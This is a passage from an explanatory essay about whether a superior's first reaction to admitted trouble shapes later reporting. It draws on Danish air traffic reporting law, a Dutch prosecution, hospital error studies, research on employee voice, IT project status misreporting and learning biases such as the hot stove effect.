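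The law also made reporting compulsory, and a controller who keeps quiet risks a fine. Pilots have the same duty, so a controller who lets two aircraft get too close has to assume that one of the pilots will report it. The pilot's report does not incriminate the controller as long as the controller reports the same event. In Ines's calculation, this arrangement reduces what a controller loses by admitting a mistake, *C*, and raises both the chance of discovery, *p*, and the harm from discovery, *L*.

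Two sets of figures show what followed. GAIN's figures come from Naviair. Denmark's aviation regulator supplied the others for *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), Denmark's paper for an international conference in Montreal.

| What people reported | Before the law | After the law | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events of all kinds in air traffic control | 15 in a year | 980 in the first year | GAIN |
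| Losses of separation only | 15 in a year | 40 to 50 in the first year | GAIN |
| Pilots' reports on flight operations | Not given | Up by more than 75 per cent | Denmark |
| Events of all kinds in Danish aviation | Not given | 3,617 in 2002 | Denmark |

The rise from 15 to 980 reports is largely due to counting different things. The 15 earlier reports were losses of separation, whereas the 980 also include radio failures, small deviations from procedure and much else that controllers had to report under the new rules. Losses of separation alone roughly tripled, which is a fairer comparison and still an impressive increase. The two sources roughly agree, since about 24 per cent of the 3,617 reports in 2002, or some 870, concerned air traffic.

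Several things changed together, as at Ford, so the tripling of reports does not show that immunity made controllers more honest. It need not mean that they made more mistakes either. Controllers now had a legal duty to report, and Naviair wrote to every one of them to explain the system and held briefings, where many raised worries about confidentiality. Some may have reported because they felt safe and others because they did not want a fine.

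The reports were useful whatever the motive behind them. Many described situations in which an aircraft or vehicle could have strayed onto a runway in use, and the authorities and air traffic services acted on them. Neither source gives figures beyond the first two years, so it is unclear whether controllers kept reporting at the higher rate. SKYbrary still described the system in the present tense in October 2024.

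### A prosecution in the Netherlands

Dutch air traffic controllers had the opposite experience. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was taking off in poor visibility from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway and had to stop. Prosecutors took three controllers to court. The court found them "not to be devoid of blame" but did not punish them. According to Moxon, writing for the aviation news service FlightGlobal, controllers then filed half as many incident reports. "We are still suffering because of it," said Eric Kroese, the head of the Dutch air traffic service.

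Because the court imposed no penalty, the prosecution itself was probably enough to frighten other controllers. A controller deciding whether to report a mistake has to consider months of dealing with lawyers as well as a possible sentence. Moxon does not say how many reports there had been before, or whether the three controllers had reported the event themselves. If they had not, the prosecutors were punishing a failure rather than an admission, but the controllers' colleagues still became less willing to admit mistakes.

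Kroese had an interest in blaming the prosecutors, but his case still helps address a weakness in the Danish evidence. The rise in reports in Denmark could have come entirely from the new duty to report, whereas nothing in Moxon's account suggests that Dutch controllers' duties had changed. Their legal risk appeared to have grown, and they reported less. The evidence from both countries makes it likely that legal risk has an effect of its own, but doesn't show how large that effect is.

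### What each form can and cannot do

A gesture such as the champagne is inexpensive, quick and easy to understand, and a leader can make it without anyone's permission. But people have to guess whether the leader will do it again, and once the leader has gone, they have to guess what their successor will do. Von Braun ran the Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville for its first ten years and then moved to NASA's headquarters. McCool believed he had used the story of the bottle in a talk as late as 1995, a quarter of a century after von Braun left Marshall. An engineer there in 1995 needed to know how the current director would take bad news, and the old story was poor evidence of that.

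The Danish law binds whoever runs Naviair, even someone who despises mistakes. From its first day it covered pilots, controllers and aircraft mechanics throughout the country. It also protects people who have no reason to trust their superior. A gesture such as applause cannot easily do that, because people who distrust a superior will distrust the applause too.

Any such law has to exclude some people, however, and those who might be excluded will still hesitate to report. The psychologist James Reason estimates in his foreword to GAIN's report that organisations judge only about 10 per cent of the actions behind bad events to be blameworthy. Even so, a controller who has just made a serious mistake may wonder whether an investigator will judge it blameworthy, and has 72 hours to decide whether to report it. A law also cannot stop a supervisor from being cold to someone who has reported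 a mistake, or from passing them over for an interesting job. Denmark dealt with this by keeping the names of people who reported secret. Secrecy would not protect Ines, because everyone knows the billing software is her project.

A law does not provide help by itself either, so in Denmark Naviair had to add it. Naviair set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists, who reply to the controller when a report comes in and again when they have finished with it. Twice a year, groups of controllers meet to discuss recent events, with replays of the radar recordings where possible. GAIN warns that without useful feedback, staff will regard reporting as a "paper-pushing" exercise. The Danish rule therefore came with a routine much like Google's, and it probably would not work for long without one.

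Even then, the help differed from what Fields got. The controller's two aircraft have already passed each other, the missile is in pieces and the Google service is running again, so all three reporters are admitting something that is over. Others can learn from it, but the reporter no longer needs help. Ines's project is still going wrong, and she needs another engineer by next week. The value of help to her, *H*, could be large, and a promise not to punish her would not change it. Protecting people from punishment without also helping them may therefore achieve less for troubled projects than it did for Danish controllers.

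Routines such as Google's fall somewhere between the gesture and the law. They can survive a change of leader if the criteria are written down and people are used to them, and they can bring colleagues with relevant knowledge to a problem. But a busy manager can let them lapse without repealing anything. Reviews get shorter, someone skips a postmortem because the quarter is ending, and after a year the team fills in the form only as a formality.

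### Why the failed attempts are hard to find

The 1998 interview with McCool also includes a story that von Braun or Rees reportedly used to tell over dinner. During the war, after Hitler had cut back support for the V-2 rocket, their team placed about ten film crews around the site of a promising test. They edited the footage of this single flight to look like many flights and showed the film in Berlin. McCool advised the interviewer to use the story without checking it, "whether fact or fiction". If it is true, von Braun, who sent the champagne, had once given his own superiors a grossly misleading status report. Ward's article about the lessons of von Braun's career, published in NASA's magazine *ASK*, includes the champagne story but omits the one about the film.

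Some of this selection is unintentional. Suppose a chief executive applauds the first red chart, but the other charts are still green the next Thursday. There is no memorable scene to describe, and nobody can even be sure that the applause failed, because a chart that conceals trouble looks like a chart with no trouble to conceal. The chief executive is unlikely to give talks about it, and the executives who kept quiet cannot tell the story without admitting what they hid. Somebody who showed red and was later pushed out would have a story to tell, but a smaller audience than Mulally had.

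When people retell successes more often than failures, a method can seem far more reliable than it is. Suppose a hundred chief executives applaud a first admission, and openness follows at ten companies but not at the other ninety. If people retell half of the successes and one of the failures, a reader will come across five successes and one failure. The method will seem to work five times out of six when it works one time in ten. These numbers are invented, and the true rate could be much higher, but the stories would look much the same either way.

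Collections of cases can also miss failed attempts. GAIN looked for organisations that had begun to introduce protected reporting, and it concedes that the four it describes had "various levels of success". It probably would not have heard of an airline that tried for a year and gave up.

People also retell stories of punishment selectively, favouring the ones where it backfired. The prosecution at Schiphol became a standard warning because reports fell so sharply afterwards. There must have been other prosecutions after which controllers went on reporting as before, but nobody had any reason to mention those at a safety workshop. Readers therefore hear mostly about rewards that worked and punishments that backfired. The cases most likely to be missing are the ones that would count against the idea, where rewards changed nothing or punishments did no harm to reporting.

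This problem affects the Danish figures less than the champagne story, because Naviair would have had a figure for its first year whether reports rose or fell. But Denmark might not have presented the figures in Montreal if reports had fallen.

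## Does a superior's reaction to one piece of bad news change the next report?

Researchers can avoid some of this selection by choosing whom to study before anyone knows the outcome. Amy Edmondson, who later co-wrote the Harvard case on Ford, did this in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a study of drug errors in hospitals, and got the opposite of the result she expected. She selected eight units at random from two teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the wards and collecting confidential written reports. Edmondson also surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about the units and their nurse managers, and 159 replied.

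The recorded error rate was higher in units where the staff thought more of their nurse manager, although she had expected the better-led units to make fewer errors. Rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. The correlation between the error rate and the manager's coaching was .74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The error rate correlated about as strongly with the quality of relationships in the unit and with how well the staff thought the unit performed.

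### Why more reports can be good news

The number of recorded errors is the number people make multiplied by the share that comes to light. A good manager may reduce the number of errors while increasing the share that comes to light. Suppose the staff of one ward make 30 errors a month, of which 6 come to light, and the staff of another make 20, of which 15 come to light. The second ward's record looks two and a half times as bad, although its patients are safer. If a new manager cuts the first ward's errors to 20 and doubles the share that comes to light, the recorded number still rises from 6 to 8.

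Edmondson's data suggest that the well-liked managers had more candid staff, not more careless ones. Errors known only because somebody volunteered them correlated .79 with the manager's coaching, while errors that also turned up in the charts correlated .31. Drug harm that involved no human error was unrelated to the staff's ratings, so the open units probably did not just have more vulnerable patients. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, visited every unit and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. With one exception, the ranking closely followed the error rates.

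The interviews show that staff were reacting to how managers and colleagues treated mistakes. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a staff member in a more open unit who trusted colleagues "not to make me feel worse than I do already". Managers in that unit often discussed their own mistakes.

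With only eight units, however, the gap between .79 and .31 could easily be due to chance. The survey item closest to Ines's worry, whether the unit holds mistakes against people, correlated only .44 with the error rate, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also concedes that researchers can rarely separate the errors people make from the errors somebody detects, so her open units may have made fewer errors, more, or the same number.

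The red charts at Ford and the extra reports in Denmark could reflect more candor or more trouble, and the drop in Dutch reports could in principle mean that controllers had become more careful. A superior can partly resolve this ambiguity by looking for failures that were discovered in another way. Suppose Ines's director sees red marks rise from two to six in a year. The director can count the projects that failed without ever being marked red. If that number fell from five to one, managers have probably become more candid about much the same amount of trouble. If it stayed at five, the company probably has more projects in trouble.

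### Six months with a new supervisor

Edmondson's comparison cannot show whether a nurse manager's relaxed response to mistakes makes staff more candid, or whether having candid staff makes it easier for the manager to be relaxed. To find out whether a superior's reactions change later reports, researchers have to follow the same people over time, preferably from the day they start working together.

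Li and Tangirala (2021), in *How Voice Emerges and Develops in Newly Formed Supervisor-Employee Dyads*, followed 403 new pairs of employees and supervisors for six months. Management researchers use "voice" to mean speaking up to a superior with a suggestion or concern. Employees with more proactive personalities, who tend to start changes without being asked, spoke up more at the beginning. If their supervisor was similarly proactive, these employees spoke up more over time, and the increase accelerated. If the supervisor was not, they gradually stopped speaking up.

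In Maryland Smith's *Here’s What Happens When New Employees Speak Up* (2021), Tangirala attributes this to encouragement. Some managers welcomed the first ideas, and discussions became more enthusiastic each month. With others there was "more and more silence". The managers' own performance rose or fell with how much their employees spoke up. This account, which comes from interviews, is plausible, but Li and Tangirala's statistical predictor was how well the supervisor's and employee's personalities matched, so the effect of the supervisor's reactions is an inference. Two people who both like changing things may simply have more to talk about.

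*I spoke up, did you hear?*, a smaller study, looks more directly at what happens after an employee speaks up. It compares how much 191 employees said they had spoken up with how much their managers thought they had. When the two agreed, the employees felt more respected for their ideas, and the paper argues that this affects whether employees go on to pursue changes. If that is right, a superior can discourage the next report without being harsh, just by failing to notice the last one.

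### How superiors usually take it

Much of the research gives employees good reason to expect a poor reception. In *The risks and rewards of speaking up*, Burris (2012) found that across 281 restaurants, people who challenged existing practices got worse performance ratings than people who defended them. He found the same in two experiments, one with 45 business students and professionals playing the manager and one with 51 teams of undergraduates. In the first experiment, the people playing managers also considered the challengers less loyal and more threatening.

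NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* describes a similar pattern among 315 pairs of leaders and followers in China and 528 American adults who imagined being a leader. Leaders felt threatened by employees who raised concerns and so gave them less power, unless those employees also helped them a good deal with their work. For Ines, this means that the same red mark may do her less harm if she spent June helping the director with something else, though relying on such help is a poor way for the director to find out about problems with the billing software.

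A University of Notre Dame study suggests that a friendly relationship with a manager doesn't solve this. Charlice Hurst and colleagues gave 214 employees an imaginary decision and had them choose between voicing a concern about it and pointing out an opportunity. Those who were closer to their manager were less likely to voice the concern. The 55 managers were also no more receptive to concerns from employees they were close to. Hurst's explanation is that people who get on well with the boss have something to lose. This need not contradict Edmondson, since a nurse can trust a manager to be fair about mistakes without being the manager's friend.

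Hurst and her colleagues also found that most employees thought it important to put things positively to a manager, but only about a third of managers said they preferred it. Burris's results suggest that the managers were flattering themselves, rather than that the employees were too pessimistic.

### Silence, explanation and action

A superior can respond well by thanking the person, explaining a decision, offering help or acting on the report. Mulally did several of these at once. Researchers have studied ordinary employees to try to find out which matters most. Bergeron, Rochford and Cooper (2023), in *Actions Speak Louder Than (Listening to) Words*, a report from the Center for Creative Leadership, asked 150 full-time workers to describe one time when somebody at work had listened to them and one when somebody had not. In 133 of the incidents, the worker had been speaking up to a superior.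 The workers named the most important thing that had made them feel heard or ignored, and the table gives each answer as a share of all the behaviours they named.

| What the superior did or failed to do | Felt heard | Felt ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Acted, or did nothing | 39% | 28% |
| Affirmed the employee's value, or belittled it | 14% | 16% |
| Supported the idea, or brushed it aside | 13% | 22% |
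| Acknowledged the issue, or denied it | 10% | 14% |
| Gave time and attention, or did not | 10% | 7% |
| Asked questions | 9% | Not listed |
| Took notes, made eye contact and the like | 5% | Not listed |

Bergeron and colleagues re-examined the incidents and found that the superior had taken some action in 85 per cent of those in which the worker felt heard, and had taken no action in 98 per cent of the others. The real difference is probably smaller, because workers who got what they asked for are likely to remember their boss as attentive.

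The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 187 employees. Each read about an imaginary meeting in which they suggested improvements to a plan for merging two departments, and the manager thanked them. A few weeks later the final plan arrived. For half the participants it included a number of their suggestions, and for the other half it included none. When asked whether the manager had listened, those whose ideas the manager had used gave an average rating of 6.27 out of 7, and the others gave 2.88. The researchers reported this gap as 1.23 standard deviations, but that figure seems to be the standard deviation itself, and the other statistics imply a very large gap of about 2.8 standard deviations.

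Participants then imagined noticing things that could endanger the merger, and rated how likely they were to speak up in future. The correlation of .57 between the manager's action and this rating implies a difference of about 1.7 points out of 7. Thanks did little to encourage participants whose suggestions were ignored, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of thanks because every participant received them. Some of the difference could also come from how the manager sent the plan. The manager who used the suggestions emailed it to the employee personally, while the manager who ignored them sent it to the whole department.

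For Ines, action would mean help, such as an engineer or a later launch date. Some of the workers' incidents involved that kind of help. One worker reported a fault to a boss who promised to look into it, and "the next day it was fixed". But the experiment tested whether a manager adopted ideas, and neither study separates practical help for someone in trouble from other kinds of action.

Superiors often cannot act on a suggestion, because the idea is bad or the money has run out. Danielle King, Ann Marie Ryan and Linn Van Dyne studied how the way they explain a rejection affects whether people speak up again. *How bosses react influences whether workers speak up* (2019), an announcement from Rice University, describes two studies. In one, 197 workers recalled a suggestion that their supervisor had rejected, how well the supervisor had explained the decision and how likely they were to speak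 up again. In the other, 223 students played interns at a marketing firm and could suggest improvements to its advertising. The boss rejected every suggestion with an explanation that was either considerate or blunt and either detailed or vague, and the students could then make more suggestions. King says in Canadian HR Reporter's *Bosses’ reaction influences whether workers speak up* that in both studies only the considerateness of the explanation affected how safe people felt, and that this feeling affected whether they intended to speak up again.

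An earlier version of the student experiment better shows how large the effect is. King (2015), in *Voice Resilience*, analysed 324 students who received the boss's reply three to five days after making their suggestions. Considerate wording made them feel safer, but the result was significant only after King adjusted for differences such as self-esteem and resilience. The wording's indirect effect on how many suggestions they made the second time was borderline significant. The results may be weak partly because the contrast was mild. On a five-point scale, students rated the considerate refusals 2.99 for sensitivity on average and the blunt ones 2.42, so they found even the considerate boss only moderately sensitive.

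When King's students heard that the boss would not use their ideas, those who got no explanation had less faith that speaking up was worthwhile than those who got a detailed and considerate one, but about as much as those who got a vague and blunt one. Students who received a bonus instead of an explanation did not differ significantly from those given either kind of explanation. King did not tell them how large the bonus was, but the result is still a small reason to doubt that von Braun's champagne would have worked much better than a decent conversation.

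Findings from research on companies that invite ideas from the public match King's on detail but not on silence. *Idea Rejected, Tie Formed*, by Henning Piezunka and Linus Dahlander, examines people whose first submission to an organisation is not accepted. According to the business school INSEAD, even a bare rejection kept these newcomers more engaged than no answer. INSEAD Knowledge adds that discussing the idea more thoroughly or addressing the person by name made no difference, but writing in a style similar to the contributor's helped. A stranger who hears nothing may wonder whether the idea arrived, whereas King's students knew that their boss had received and rejected their ideas. That could explain why a poor answer was better than silence for the newcomers but not for King's students.

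Rejection may even motivate some people. RSM, the business school in Rotterdam, reports research by Dirk Deichmann in which employees whose first idea had been unsuccessful came back with more innovative ones. But these were the employees whom rejection had not put off, and they may have been more determined or inventive to begin with.

King's results also bear on whether people keep quiet because speaking up is dangerous or because it is useless, the distinction between *C* and *H* in Ines's calculation. The students' belief that speaking up could achieve something predicted how many suggestions they made in the second round (standardised coefficient .23), but their feeling of safety did not (.06). An article from SIOP, a society of workplace psychologists, cites evidence that people may stay silent more often from apathy than from fear. This is easy to believe for suggestions, since an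 intern risks very little by offering an unwanted idea about an advertisement. Fear probably matters more to somebody who has to report that her own project is failing.

### The superior's own example

A superior can also be the first to admit a fault. In *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, Coutifaris and Grant (2021) randomly assigned leaders in real workplaces to ask their teams for feedback or to share criticism they had received. They measured psychological safety, a group's shared belief that nobody will suffer for speaking up or admitting an error. A year later, sharing criticism had raised it, but asking for feedback had not.

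Interviews after two years suggested why. Leaders who asked for feedback sometimes responded defensively or took no visible action, and employees lost faith in the exercise. Leaders who shared criticism of themselves had publicly committed to continuing, and their employees began to give more honest feedback in return. These leaders kept their reputation for competence. Ines's director could easily try this before July by describing an earlier launch they had misjudged. *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain* offers some of the best evidence that a superior's behaviour has a lasting effect, because it assigned leaders' approaches at random. However, it measured teams' beliefs, and a team can believe it is safe to admit failure before anyone has done so.

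Psychological safety can rise even when the leader discloses nothing. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2025), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, encouraged managers at a global healthcare company to hold regular one-to-one meetings and randomly varied the topic. Meetings about employees' psychological needs increased psychological safety. Training the people who have to speak up, however, may not be enough. Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015), in *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room*, found that a workshop on speaking up did not make anaesthetists speak up more in a simulated operation.

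Public praise may have a side effect on colleagues. *Does Voice Endorsement by Supervisors Enhance or Constrain Voicer's Personal Initiative?* collected 787 daily observations from 180 employees and largely supported the prediction that a supervisor's backing makes people feel proud but also envied. *Strengthening Supervisor Bonds but Impairing Coworker Relations?* (2025) argues that such backing can bring people closer to the supervisor while harming their relations with coworkers. People are less likely to envy a colleague with a failing project than one with a brilliant idea, so this may be a minor concern for Ines. It would become a larger one if the director praised red marks so warmly that the managers of healthy projects felt neglected.

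### Bad news about software projects

Studies of software projects are closer to Ines's situation, because they concern reports that a project is in trouble. Carrier Management (2014) published a summary of 14 such studies, written by some of the researchers who did them. Besides the influence of climate, the researchers found that many employees put a positive spin on their reports mainly because the reader has more power.

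The largest piece of evidence about the relationship between project managers and executives is a 2009 survey of 561 project managers by Iacovou, Thompson and Smith. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) reviews earlier work and reports that misreporting varied with the executive's power, how well the executive communicated and how much the project manager trusted the executive. Optimistically slanted reports were also of lower quality. But the survey measured the relationship as it stood and did not vary the executive's behavior. Misreporting may itself cause distrust, since a manager who has sent overly optimistic reports for months may come to distrust the executive who is about to find out.

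Other surveys in the same review show that the superior is only part of the explanation. People misreported less in organisations they thought followed rules strictly, and more in those where they thought everyone put their own interests first. Ambitious people and those more willing to take risks were also more likely to misreport. A kind director might therefore get a truthful report from one manager and another yellow from a more ambitious one.

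Keil and colleagues studied how reporting changed over the course of live projects. An oversight board in one American state reviewed every major computer project each month and gave it a colour rating. The board could withdraw a project's certification, which cut off its funding. When the researchers chose nine projects to study, the board rated eight green and one yellow. They interviewed 95 people, some more than once, including project managers, programmers, users, contractors and board members.

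On some of the projects, the team felt that the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and did nothing for the project, so it became defensive in its reports. The auditors took this for deception or incompetence and looked harder. That confirmed the team's opinion of them, and its next reports were even more defensive. This cycle is unusually direct evidence that a recipient's reaction to one report can change the next, in this case for the worse.

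The cycle also shows a limit of relying on discovery. In Ines's calculation, closer scrutiny should favour admission, because it raises *p*, the chance that the trouble comes out anyway. The state's auditors presumably raised *p*, but the teams got no help from them and expected harsh treatment, so *H* was low and *C* was high. On some projects, this apparently outweighed the greater risk of being caught. Denmark also raised the chance of discovery, but it promised immunity to controllers who reported first. Keil and colleagues had no unaudited projects for comparison, so they could not rule out that the teams would have misreported even more without the scrutiny. Their interviews make the cycle credible but do not show how common it is.

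### How close the studies come to the first reaction

Most of this research is about suggestions. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), a review of what follows when employees speak up, distinguishes proposals for improvement from warnings about harm, which are riskier because they can make the listener defensive. An admission is riskier still, because the speaker is at least partly responsible for the trouble. A result about a rejected advertising idea may therefore understate how much a superior's anger matters to someone reporting trouble, and overstate how much it matters whether the superior adopts a proposal.

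Nieberle and Fladerer also complain that researchers use "endorsement" for many different responses by managers. This makes it hard to compare thanks, help and action across studies, because a manager who says "good idea" and one who finds the money for it may both count as endorsing it. *Speaking up at Work* (2026) notes that research on how supervisors respond is fairly new, so better evidence may come. For now, action has the strongest evidence for getting people to speak up again. There is weaker evidence that a considerate explanation can substitute when action is impossible.

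Another weakness is that many studies ask people what they would do. Keil and colleagues list seven laboratory experiments on reporting bad news about software projects, and the participants in all seven read imaginary scenarios. In her thesis, King measured both what students said they would do and what they did. Their stated willingness to speak up had a correlation of only .13 with the number of suggestions they then made. Some students may have been willing but short of ideas. Even so, the 1.7-point difference in Bergeron and colleagues' experiment could be much smaller in a real office.

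In one sense, King's student experiments isolate a first reaction. The students had never dealt with this boss before, were randomly assigned a reply, and could then choose whether to speak again. Piezunka and Dahlander's newcomers were also getting their first response, this time from a real organisation, though companies may have replied more often to people who seemed promising. Nobody in either study had admitted a failure. King also had to exclude 139 of the 532 students who began her 2015 study because they made no suggestion at the start. These students felt less safe and had less faith in speaking up, so her results don't cover the people a superior would find hardest to persuade to speak up.

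None of these studies compares a first reaction with later ones. An experiment that did so would need people to report several of their own failures to the same superior, and would have to vary each reply separately. A simulated workplace would make this practical. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), for example, researchers had 55 medical students assist at a mock operation with a senior surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged them, to see whether they would speak up about a surgical mistake. A longer version could give each student several mistakes of their own to report. The surgeon would respond to some students with anger after the first report and kindness after the second, and to others in the reverse order. The third report would show which reaction had more effect.

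## Why would the first reaction count for more than later ones?

There is good reason to expect that anger followed by kindness would leave people more reluctant to report than kindness followed by anger, though nobody seems to have tested this. People learn how a leader takes bad news only when someone delivers it. Those who expect punishment keep quiet, and as long as everyone keeps quiet, they can't find out if they are wrong.

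### The hot stove effect

This trap is a case of the *hot stove effect*, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one (retold in *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*). In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that learners who repeat what went well become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. People who overrate an option keep choosing it and soon discover their mistake, but people who underrate it stop choosing it and so never discover theirs. The bias works particularly against risky and unfamiliar options, and admitting trouble is both for a manager who has never reported a project as red.

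The cat gave up stove lids altogether, but the bias can arise even if people only try something less often after a bad result. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner twice tries an option whose true average is zero. The learner then tries it ten more times if the average result is above zero, but only once more if it is below. A learner who starts with an average of +1 averages it with ten new results and can expect to finish at about 0.17. One who starts at −1 adds a single new result and can expect to finish at about −0.67. Overall, 59 per cent of learners finish below zero, although they only average what they saw. Even ideal statisticians, who allow for how little evidence they have, end up on the pessimistic side 53 to 58 per cent of the time in Denrell's examples.

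The bias fades with enough experience, but few project managers admit to a failing project often enough to benefit. It also grows in proportion to how much the results vary. If the same is true of superiors' reactions, a director who is charming one week and furious the next will make people more pessimistic than one who is always mildly irritated, even if the average is the same.

People who expect to be punished for raising concerns are sometimes right. NC State reported that leaders tend to give less power to people who raise concerns, and someone with such a superior may be wise to keep quiet. Silence is a mistake only if the superior is kinder than people believe, perhaps because a new one has arrived or the old one has changed. Denrell and March note that slower learning and poorer memory weaken the bias, but also make people stick longer with options that really are bad. A manager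 who has forgotten last year's reprimand will speak up again, which works out well only if the director has become more receptive.

### One case, two outcomes

In an invented example, Marek works at the same water company as Ines, and his project to replace customers' meters is also in trouble. His belief about the director is as strong as if he had seen four people admit trouble and the director punish three of them, so he puts the chance of punishment at 0.75. Punishment would do him 10 units of harm, which makes the expected harm from admitting trouble 7.5. The expected harm from silence is 7, because he might get away with it, so he keeps quiet.

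Now suppose Ines marks her project red before Marek chooses his colour. He adds her case to his four and recalculates the chance.

| What Marek has seen since | Expected chance of punishment | Expected cost of admission | What he does (silence costs 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 7.5 | Keeps quiet |
| One safe admission | 0.60 | 6.0 | Speaks |
| One punished admission | 0.80 | 8.0 | Keeps quiet |
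| One safe, then one punished | 0.67 | 6.7 | Speaks |
| One safe, then two punished | 0.71 | 7.1 | Keeps quiet |

If the director thanks Ines, Marek speaks up. If the director punishes her, Marek and everyone who thinks like him keep quiet. His estimate then stays at 0.80 because he sees no new cases, even if the director would have treated the next person kindly.

This is why the order of reactions matters. One safe case and one punished case would bring Marek's estimate to 0.67 in either order, which is low enough for him to speak up. But if the punishment comes first, nobody speaks up afterwards, so the director has no chance to supply the safe case. Early cases also move the estimate further, because Marek has less to weigh them against. The first safe case lowers it by 15 percentage points, the second by 10 and the tenth by less than 2.

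One safe admission can also lead to another. Suppose Petra shares Marek's belief but expects a harm of only 5.5 from staying silent. After Ines's safe admission, Petra still expects a harm of 6 from speaking, so she waits. If Marek then speaks and comes to no harm, her estimate for speaking drops to 5 and she speaks too. In a group whose members differ as much as these two, openness would spread over several weeks, as in one of Mulally's accounts of Ford, while a group of people like Marek would change all at once.

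### What the others can see

All this assumes that Marek knows what happened to Ines. If the director thanks her privately, only Ines learns from it, and she had already decided to speak. If the director thanks her in front of twenty project managers, each of them gets another example of how the director treats people who report trouble.

People seem to learn from what happens to their colleagues. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees who were taking part-time management classes. Of these, 34 had at some time felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Some had learned from their own experience, including a man who received unkind emails after suggesting new ideas at a meeting. Others had learned only by watching or listening. A woman in financial services expected to get nowhere because a colleague had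 raised the same matter and the boss had answered, "you got what you deserved". About three-quarters of the 34 believed that colleagues were keeping quiet about the same issue. In such a group, each person may be waiting to see how the boss responds when someone else speaks up.

A good reaction can spread in the same way. Nieberle and Fladerer cite studies in which employees who saw a manager back a colleague's idea became more likely to speak up themselves. But they also cite evidence that managers feel more threatened when challenged in public, so a good reaction is harder to give where it would reach the most people. A director who is unsure of staying calm could hear the news privately and, if Ines agrees, thank her in front of the others afterwards.

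Colleagues may learn from seeing someone's choice even when they don't see the reaction to it. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, simulated groups choosing repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one that paid better on average. Members could see what others chose but not what they earned. Those who learned alone often abandoned the risky option after a bad result, whereas a moderate tendency to copy others kept many of them trying it. Experiments with 585 people fitted this pattern. In some simulations, however, strong copying made matters worse. If every chart is already green, people who copy their colleagues will probably report green too.

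### Who goes first

The first person to admit trouble is likely to have little to lose or to be unable to hide the trouble for long. Both were true of Fields, who had an insecure job and dealers waiting for his cars. Junior people are less likely to go first. About a third of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed mentioned their inexperience, short tenure or low rank when explaining their silence. NYU Stern describes three studies in which people who felt they had little power were more inclined to withhold information, although much less so if they considered their supervisor open to input.

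The people most likely to go first may be the least convincing examples. If Marek thinks Ines is the director's favourite, he may give her safe admission only a quarter of the usual weight. His estimate then falls to 0.71, and he keeps quiet. He may be wrong about favourites, since Hurst and her colleagues found that employees who were close to their manager were less willing to voice a concern. But Nieberle and Fladerer cite evidence that people gossip more unkindly about someone whose idea the manager has backed if they think that person spoke up to get ahead.

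A leader can't applaud a report of trouble until somebody makes one, and Mulally sat through weeks of green charts before that happened. (Training an AI model has the same problem, because a grader can't reward an admission the model never makes.) A leader who doesn't want to wait can try to prompt the first report. Ines's director could begin by admitting to a misjudged launch, though this would show only that the director forgives their own mistakes. Agreeing in advance on what counts as red, much as Google's teams agree on what requires a postmortem, would eventually oblige somebody to report it.

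The director could also ask about small troubles first. A late delivery is easy to admit, and a kind response to it is still some evidence that reporting trouble is safe. In Smith School of Business' *How Leaders Can Help Teams Find Their Voice*, the management researcher Kyle Brykman similarly suggests that managers explore even some ideas they disagree with, if these are cheap and low-risk, because the next idea may be the one they need.

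### How well the argument holds up

Marek's numbers are invented, and none of these studies measured what employees believed about a superior before and after a first reaction. The claim that the first reaction outweighs later ones is an inference from the theory of learning, and researchers have tested only parts of the argument.

The most relevant test is an experiment in *How Leaders Inspire Voice* (Brykman and Maerz, 2022), in which 42 teams, with 154 members in all, spent three seven-minute sessions thinking up new products. The researchers had trained each team's leader either to accept ideas or to reject them. Members were more willing to speak up under accepting leaders, apparently because of the atmosphere that the leaders' earlier responses had created. According to Smith School of Business, this atmosphere formed within the first few interactions and then reinforced itself. Brykman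 said that leaders who keep rejecting ideas will stop receiving them.

That is the hot stove effect seen from the leader's side. But the experiment compared accepting leaders with rejecting ones, not an early rejection with a late one. It also measured willingness to speak, which in King's thesis was a poor predictor of what people did.

Some support comes from real jobs, where Maryland Smith reports that many new employees stop trying if their manager doesn't encourage them right away. But they fell silent over months, so the first several reactions probably mattered, not just the first.

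One safe case may also not be enough to persuade people with firm beliefs. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied taken-for-granted beliefs about the risks of speaking up, and linked them to reluctance to make even suggestions that would help the organisation. Suppose Marek's belief rested on 40 cases instead of four, and the director had punished people in 30 of them. He would still start at 0.75, but he would need to see three safe admissions before he spoke. He may never see that many if his colleagues are equally hard to persuade.

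Brykman and Maerz's results are more encouraging on this point. A welcoming atmosphere increased willingness to speak up most in the teams that had considered it especially risky. But those teams had only just met their leader, whereas Marek may have seen this director punish people. Brykman and Maerz also think people can come to feel safe in one team without changing what they believe about speaking up elsewhere, so a new director might have to make people feel safe from scratch.

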